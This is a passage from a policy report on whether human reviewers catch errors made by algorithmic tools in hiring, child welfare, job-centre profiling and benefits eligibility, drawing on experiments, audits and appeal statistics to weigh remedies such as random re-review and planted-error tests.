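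Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favoring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected the grade.

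The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone tended to favor women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory model tended to favor men. The discriminatory model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

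These changes occurred even though the professionals didn't follow the models closely. When one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The model's influence was still enough to reverse the direction of gender bias, but an agency that monitored only how often the professionals agreed with the model might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

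Automation bias is a poor explanation for this. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that people were generally reluctant to follow the models and overrode them partly to suit their own preferences. Money may also have mattered, since most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, including the discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Benefits caseworkers could face a similar conflict if a score that counts against shift workers also helps their office lower its payment error rate.

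Hiring and lending differ from benefits work, where the law usually fixes who qualifies. The study also identified discrimination by looking at thousands of choices together, and no single choice was a known error. A benefits official who sees one termination at a time likewise cannot notice that a tool recommends ending the benefits of more women than men with similar earnings. The agency has to look for that pattern in its overall results, and EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, treats human oversight alone as insufficient to prevent discrimination.

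### Child protection workers who made good use of a score

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), which studied real decisions in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone there reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator, and it sends one in about 30 percent of cases. About 170 workers took part in the trial.

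Teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of households, predicting how likely a child was to be placed in foster care within two years. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new allegation. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then compared hospital records for 4,681 children. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, though this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was statistically significant (p = 0.046).

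The teams achieved this by choosing better cases, not by opening more investigations or simply investigating the children with the highest scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. In their notes, teams with access wrote more about custody, siblings and changes in the family. Because the score had already summed up the family's history, the workers may have had more attention left for the new report. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases.

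Showing teams the score may also have reduced racial disparities. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they couldn't see the score, but at similar rates when they could. Only about 170 Black children were in the trial, so this result is uncertain.

Grimon and Mills compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, so the trial measured what the score added to human judgment. It does not prove that human oversight catches a machine's mistakes. Measuring what human judgment added to the score would have required letting the score decide a group of cases alone, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimated that comparison from the data instead and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score would have done alone. They also planted no errors, so the trial does not show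 what share of errors workers catch.

The setting gave the workers several advantages. They had read the new allegation, which the model did not use. Their training had included examples of cases where the score could mislead, such as a call that clearly describes sexual abuse of a child with no history of contact. State law requires an investigation in that case, even if the score is low. The workers also discussed each case until they all agreed. A SNAP caseworker who sees only "possible income error" on a screen has none of these advantages.

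### Remedies that researchers have tested

If reviewers miss errors, an agency could explain the system's output to them, ask them to decide before seeing it, warn them about the system's flaws, or hold them accountable for accuracy.

Explaining a model's output to reviewers has not reliably helped them catch its errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed earlier experiments and found that explanations had not helped people make better use of predictions, and that some had made people trust wrong advice more. In the Commission's study, professionals who were shown that gender affected the grade still followed the discriminatory model no less than the fair one.

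*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Participants made a guess, saw a language model's answer, and could then change their minds. Some also saw arguments, which did not improve accuracy overall, but people who saw them did better when the model was wrong. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs further testing. If it holds, arguments could be useful for an agency that worries more about wrongful terminations than about total errors.

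An explanation is probably more useful when it gives a caseworker evidence to check, such as two Social Security numbers side by side, than when it only argues for a conclusion, such as that the mother's income is too high. Gosciak and colleagues propose that chatbots quote the policy they rely on so that caseworkers can verify the answer, and are studying whether this improves accuracy. They caution that checking takes time and motivation, which staff may not have.

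Asking people to decide first gives them an independent answer to compare with the system's, but the system can still influence them. Everyone in *Confirmation bias* guessed first and then moved toward the model's answer, although less so when it was wrong. The experiment can't show whether guessing first helped, because no group saw the answer immediately. Better evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, who tested several designs that force people to think for themselves, including one that asked for a decision before revealing the AI's recommendation. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency might have trouble persuading busy staff to accept them.

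Warnings and training look weaker. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and told to verify the system's output. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies partly on keeping overseers aware of automation bias. The Commission's study also included a warning, but everyone who saw the discriminatory model received it, so its separate effect is unknown.

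Gosciak and colleagues point out that a warning can also make people distrust correct advice. Suppose a warning in the invented example raises the catch rate from 30 to 40 percent but also raises wrongful overrides from 3 to 5 percent. Reviewers would stop 320 wrongful terminations instead of 240, but they would override 460 correct ones instead of 276, so total errors would rise from 836 to 940.

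In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring caseworkers to justify only their overrides would push them toward accepting the machine's recommendations. Rechecking a random sample of both accepted recommendations and overrides would give them a reason to get each decision right.

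### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, policies and official documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches have the same two flaws.

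Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, because they defer to wrong advice and reject good advice. Police officers in London, for example, believed a live facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges an exception in a Pennsylvania county, where child welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors, but considers most of the evidence discouraging.

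The second flaw is that oversight policies make faulty systems seem acceptable. Officials can promote an algorithm as better than human judgment, then answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on frontline staff, who did not choose the system. After a false facial recognition match led to a Black man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

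The newer experiments support part of the first argument. The Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad, and the European professionals did not correct a discriminatory model even after a warning. But the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Most of the Dutch participants rejected a score that conflicted with other evidence, and the Colorado teams made better decisions with a score than without one.

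The results probably differ because the reviewers had different information. The Los Angeles caseworkers had to judge the chatbot's answers from memory. The Dutch participants had a second source, and the Colorado teams had information that the model lacked. This matches the argument that human review of benefits helps mainly when it brings in new facts. But the experiments also differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

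The Colorado trial is a bigger problem for another of Green's recommendations. Green says that if an algorithm leaves out something essential to a decision, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. The Colorado model left out the new allegation, often the most important fact in the case, and children still appear to have benefited. A tool can be useful because it does one part of the job, as long as its users know which part.

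The claim that oversight policies make bad systems seem acceptable is about politics, so none of the experiments tests it. But it fits Michigan's MiCARA and Austria's profiling of jobseekers, because officials answered concerns about both by pointing to the staff who make the final decision.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He does not conclude that software should decide alone. The Colorado trial comes close to providing the evidence he asks for, although the county collected it while using the tool on real families. The trial lasted 17 months, and the tool's main benefit appeared only in hospital records that the county did not hold. SNAP's new charges are due to start in October 2027, which gives many states a strong financial reason to buy software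 before anyone has tested it this way.

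## Review and appeal in systems already in use

A software fault in a child abuse hotline's risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally gave officials wrong scores about real families. No agency could ethically do this as an experiment, so the accident provides some of the best evidence on whether reviewers catch errors in their ordinary work.

### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

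When someone calls the hotline, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. The score estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. In the tool's early years, if the removal part of the score reached 18, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory". Staff could still decline, but only with a supervisor's approval.

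Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

Staff investigated 57 percent of the cases that the tool had wrongly labeled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 43 percent. They could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but the 43 percent figure alone greatly overstates how well, because they also overrode 34 percent of all mandatory labels. A label counts as wrong here if the tool would not have given it with correct data. Some of those families may still have needed a visit.

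Screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound, as investigators accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, outside the top range. That is less encouraging for benefits work, where fraud scores that are too high harm claimants.

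The screeners had two advantages. They could listen to the caller and open the original records, where the facts were correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, which De-Arteaga and colleagues thought might have helped. A follow-up paper, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), found no evidence that experienced screeners corrected for the fault better than others, although newer staff generally followed the scores more closely.

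The fault lasted until February 2019, about two and a half years after the tool's launch. The screeners had corrected many individual cases without realizing that the cases had a common cause.

### Caseworkers who explained the score away

Douglas County, Colorado, tested a similar score separately from the trial Grimon and Mills studied. The county gave the score to randomly chosen teams and let researchers film team meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They went through the family's history and read and discussed the new report. Teams with access to the score looked at it only after that.

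If the score matched the workers' decision, they moved on. They found middling scores uninformative, and one worker called them "useless". When a score contradicted them, they usually said the tool was mistaken because it gave too much weight to old events or to a single factor such as alcohol, or because it did not account for the family's present situation. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and identified only two cases in which a score changed the team's decision, both times toward looking into the report further.

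Some of the workers' explanations were right, since the tool did not use the new report. Others were wrong because workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, and the tool did not use those records. Everyone had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

The transcripts don't show whether the teams were right to keep their decisions. They come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were filming. Still, they suggest that asking reviewers to decide before they see a system's output may make them inclined to defend their decision. The county did not test showing reviewers the output first, so this has not been confirmed.

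### What an override rate can hide

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could apply for. Staff could change the result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, and the rate stayed below 4 percent over the system's life.

As with Austria's profiling system, a low override rate could mean that the software was nearly always right or that staff accepted whatever it recommended. Staff could also get the result they wanted by changing the information they entered, so they didn't need to override the software.

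The Polish software was probably not right that often. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60 percent of people would fall into the middle group, without statistical analysis of those people's needs. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centers called the profiling useless in their daily work. Staff had little time to reconsider a result and, according to AlgorithmWatch, feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. They had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the software.

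Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that interviews with jobseekers lasted an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question. Each counselor was responsible for an average of 234 people. Jobseekers could not see which answers the counselor had ticked, and they had no procedure for appealing the result.

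There is also evidence that staff steered the results. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff who disliked the algorithm often worked around it instead of openly correcting it. The questionnaire offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counselor described choosing "too much competition" for a homeless person, which an override log would record as agreement with the software.

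A high override rate can be misleading too. Sweden's employment service uses an algorithm to recommend which jobseekers should get help, such as coaching or training, and which should search on their own. Jobseekers could not choose their caseworker, so Rambjer (2025) could compare caseworkers fairly in *Prediction versus Discretion*. When caseworkers departed from the recommendations, help was less likely to reach the people who most needed it, and fewer people found work. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm at identifying who needed help.

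Poor judgment was probably not the only reason. Caseworkers had to record why they rejected a recommendation to give someone help. When they wrote that a person was likely to find work anyway, they were right more often than chance. Rambjer concludes that some overrides reflected other aims. For example, the algorithm recommended help for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers shifted some of that help to Swedish natives. This lowered the natives' employment and did not change the immigrants'.

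### How far child welfare resembles benefits work

The three settings for which working times are available differ in ways that probably affect how well people review a system's output.

| | Allegheny hotline | Douglas County teams | Polish job centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 25 to 35 minutes, including the written report | About 12 minutes, as a team | About 5 minutes |
| Information besides the system's result | The caller and the original records | The new report and the family's history | The jobseeker's own account |
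| Response to the system | Staff departed from 34 percent of "mandatory" labels | Scores had no significant association with decisions | Staff changed under 1 percent of results at first, and never as many as 4 percent |

A busy SNAP office is likely to resemble the Polish job centers more than the Colorado teams, because its caseworkers usually decide alone and many have long queues. The child welfare results came from trained people who had time and independent information, so an agency should not expect the same results from a caseworker who approves a termination in 40 seconds.

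In one respect, benefits work should be easier than hotline screening. A hotline screener has to judge whether a child will be in danger, which nobody can look up. A caseworker can check whether the mother of two works at a warehouse by comparing two Social Security numbers or phoning the employer. A reviewer who opens the record could catch that kind of error almost every time.

People in the two jobs also fear different mistakes. A screener worries about leaving a child in danger, which may be why the Allegheny staff were so alert to scores that were too low. A caseworker whose state faces a large bill for payment errors has more reason to worry about paying too much, which could make her quicker to question a recommendation to approve a claim than one to deny it. None of these studies tested this, but an agency could do so by measuring separately how often its staff catch wrongful approvals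 and wrongful denials.

### How many errors survive appeal

An appeal can catch an error, but few people file one. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for many Medicare patients, often require approval before paying for care. KFF, a health policy research organization, counted 3.2 million requests that the plans fully or partly denied in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of those denials, and the plans reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed decisions at least in part.

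That comes to about 306,000 successful appeals and 2.8 million denials that nobody appealed. If only 5 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 141,000 errors would have gone uncorrected. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be 2.3 million. As with the figures in *Mathews*, the reversal rate does not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

An audit published in 2022 by the federal health department's inspector general gives a better estimate. It reviewed a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019 and found that 13 percent of the denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied in 2023, about 416,000 denials would have been wrong. Even if every successful appeal had corrected one of those errors, about 110,000 would have remained. That number would be higher if some appeals succeeded only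 because a doctor sent in a missing document.

Social Security disability insurance shows a similar pattern for cash benefits. According to the agency's statistics, of every 100 workers who applied from 2010 through 2019, it approved about 21 at the first decision and another 10 on appeal. About a third of successful applicants had to appeal. About 13 percent of applicants who were not approved at first won benefits on appeal, compared with the roughly 10 percent of Medicare Advantage denials that were reversed on appeal. Again, not every reversal corrected a mistake, since an applicant's health can get worse during the wait.

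Many people lose SNAP benefits in ways that an appeal is poorly suited to fix. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* (2026) describes a study of about ten years of records from one state. The state denied nearly two thirds of new applications, more than half of them because the household had not completed the process. It also denied 32 percent of renewals for procedural reasons.

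People with no earnings, who very probably still qualified, faced the same high rate of procedural denials at renewal, though such a denial is not necessarily an agency error. People denied this way may find it quicker to reapply than to appeal, and those who do may get their food aid back without the state ever recording that it turned away an eligible person.

### A rules-engine error in Michigan

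Marie Noon's case shows how hard an appeal can be even when the mistake is obvious. Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid in Michigan in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, published with KFF Health News in July 2026, reports that the state denied her application in September and did not approve it until January 2026.

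Noon qualified under Freedom to Work, a program for disabled adults with jobs. Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled people. According to her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, the state's eligibility system failed to register Noon's disability, although the state already had the information it needed. The system then applied the wrong income formula and found that she earned too much. This is a typical rules-engine error, in which one wrong fact makes the software apply the wrong rule.

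The consulting firm Deloitte has run the system, called Bridges, since 2006. The firm told reporters it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" of Medicaid for disabled people, and Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem. Neither would answer detailed questions about Noon, so the explanation of what went wrong comes from her lawyer and state documents the reporters reviewed.

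The denial notice said that Noon was not disabled and gave incorrect information about her income. This was enough for her to find the mistake, as the courts in Idaho and Alaska wanted notices to allow. But when she called for help, state workers "didn't know anything about" Freedom to Work. As a new applicant, she had no coverage to keep while she appealed, and she paid hundreds of dollars for medicine. She said she often wanted to give up. A reviewer who had not heard of the program would probably have missed the error too, even with more time to study the file.

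Noon may not be an isolated case, since Kolosova's organization receives two or three calls a month about Freedom to Work denials. A lawsuit in Tennessee alleged that the state's Deloitte-built system did not reliably test whether disabled people qualified, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution. According to Route Fifty's *Florida’s Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* (2024), the Government Accountability Office reported that Texas, which also uses Deloitte, had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid.

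Route Fifty reports that lawyers at the Florida Health Justice Project often get coverage restored by contacting the state agency's general counsel directly, which most Floridians don't know is possible. These corrections don't appear in appeal statistics or change the agency's reversal rate, and the next person with the same problem has to find a lawyer too.

### Checks that do not depend on one reviewer

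Kolosova told reporters that something was wrong with a system that relied on "individual caseworkers to catch this". Agencies have several other ways to find errors, and some already use them.

The most informative kind of review is to decide a random sample of cases again, including denials that nobody appealed. The Labor Department requires states to do this for unemployment claims, and USDA's case and procedural error rate comes from similar reviews of SNAP denials and terminations. The sample need not be large. If a program issued a million denials and officials find 40 errors in a random sample of 400, the true error rate is probably between 7 and 13 percent.

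The second official's method matters as much as the size of the sample. She should decide the case herself before she sees the software's recommendation, and contact the claimant when the facts are in doubt.

An agency can also audit one kind of denial it has reason to distrust. Michigan audited the MiDAS fraud findings that people had not appealed and reversed about 70 percent of them.

Planted errors can show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports routinely insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans and record whether screeners notice them. Screeners also face undercover tests, and in 2015 ABC News reported that investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Published examples from benefits offices are hard to find, but the Los Angeles chatbot trial used the same idea, knowingly giving caseworkers wrong answers. An agency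 could plant errors in copies of closed cases, so that no test could affect a real person's payments.

Override logs are easy to keep, but they are useful only if someone compares them with what happened next. Rambjer could make that comparison in Sweden because the employment service had recorded the caseworkers' reasons and later knew who had found work. Allegheny County might have found the fault sooner from a log if enough screeners had written that the score seemed to leave out a family's history.

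The reasons in a log or letter must also come from the person who decided. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the Swedish service's letters, reports that the agency told caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases and not to edit the reasons the software wrote. An auditor who read those letters would learn little about the caseworkers' own reasoning.

Patterns across many cases can reveal an error that no single file would. In 2024 mental health groups warned Michigan that its system was moving disabled people from full Medicaid into Plan First, which covers only family planning and related care. State records also showed that enrollment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people had fallen by 10 percent in about four years, although Michigan attributes the drop to several other causes. In January 2025 the state changed the system so that it must consider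 every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First. Michigan says the change did not correct a system error, but the change now protects people who would never have appealed.

The state could look for cases like Noon's the same way. It could search its records for everyone it denied Medicaid for excess income despite evidence of a disability, recalculate their income under the correct rule, and reopen the cases where the result changes.
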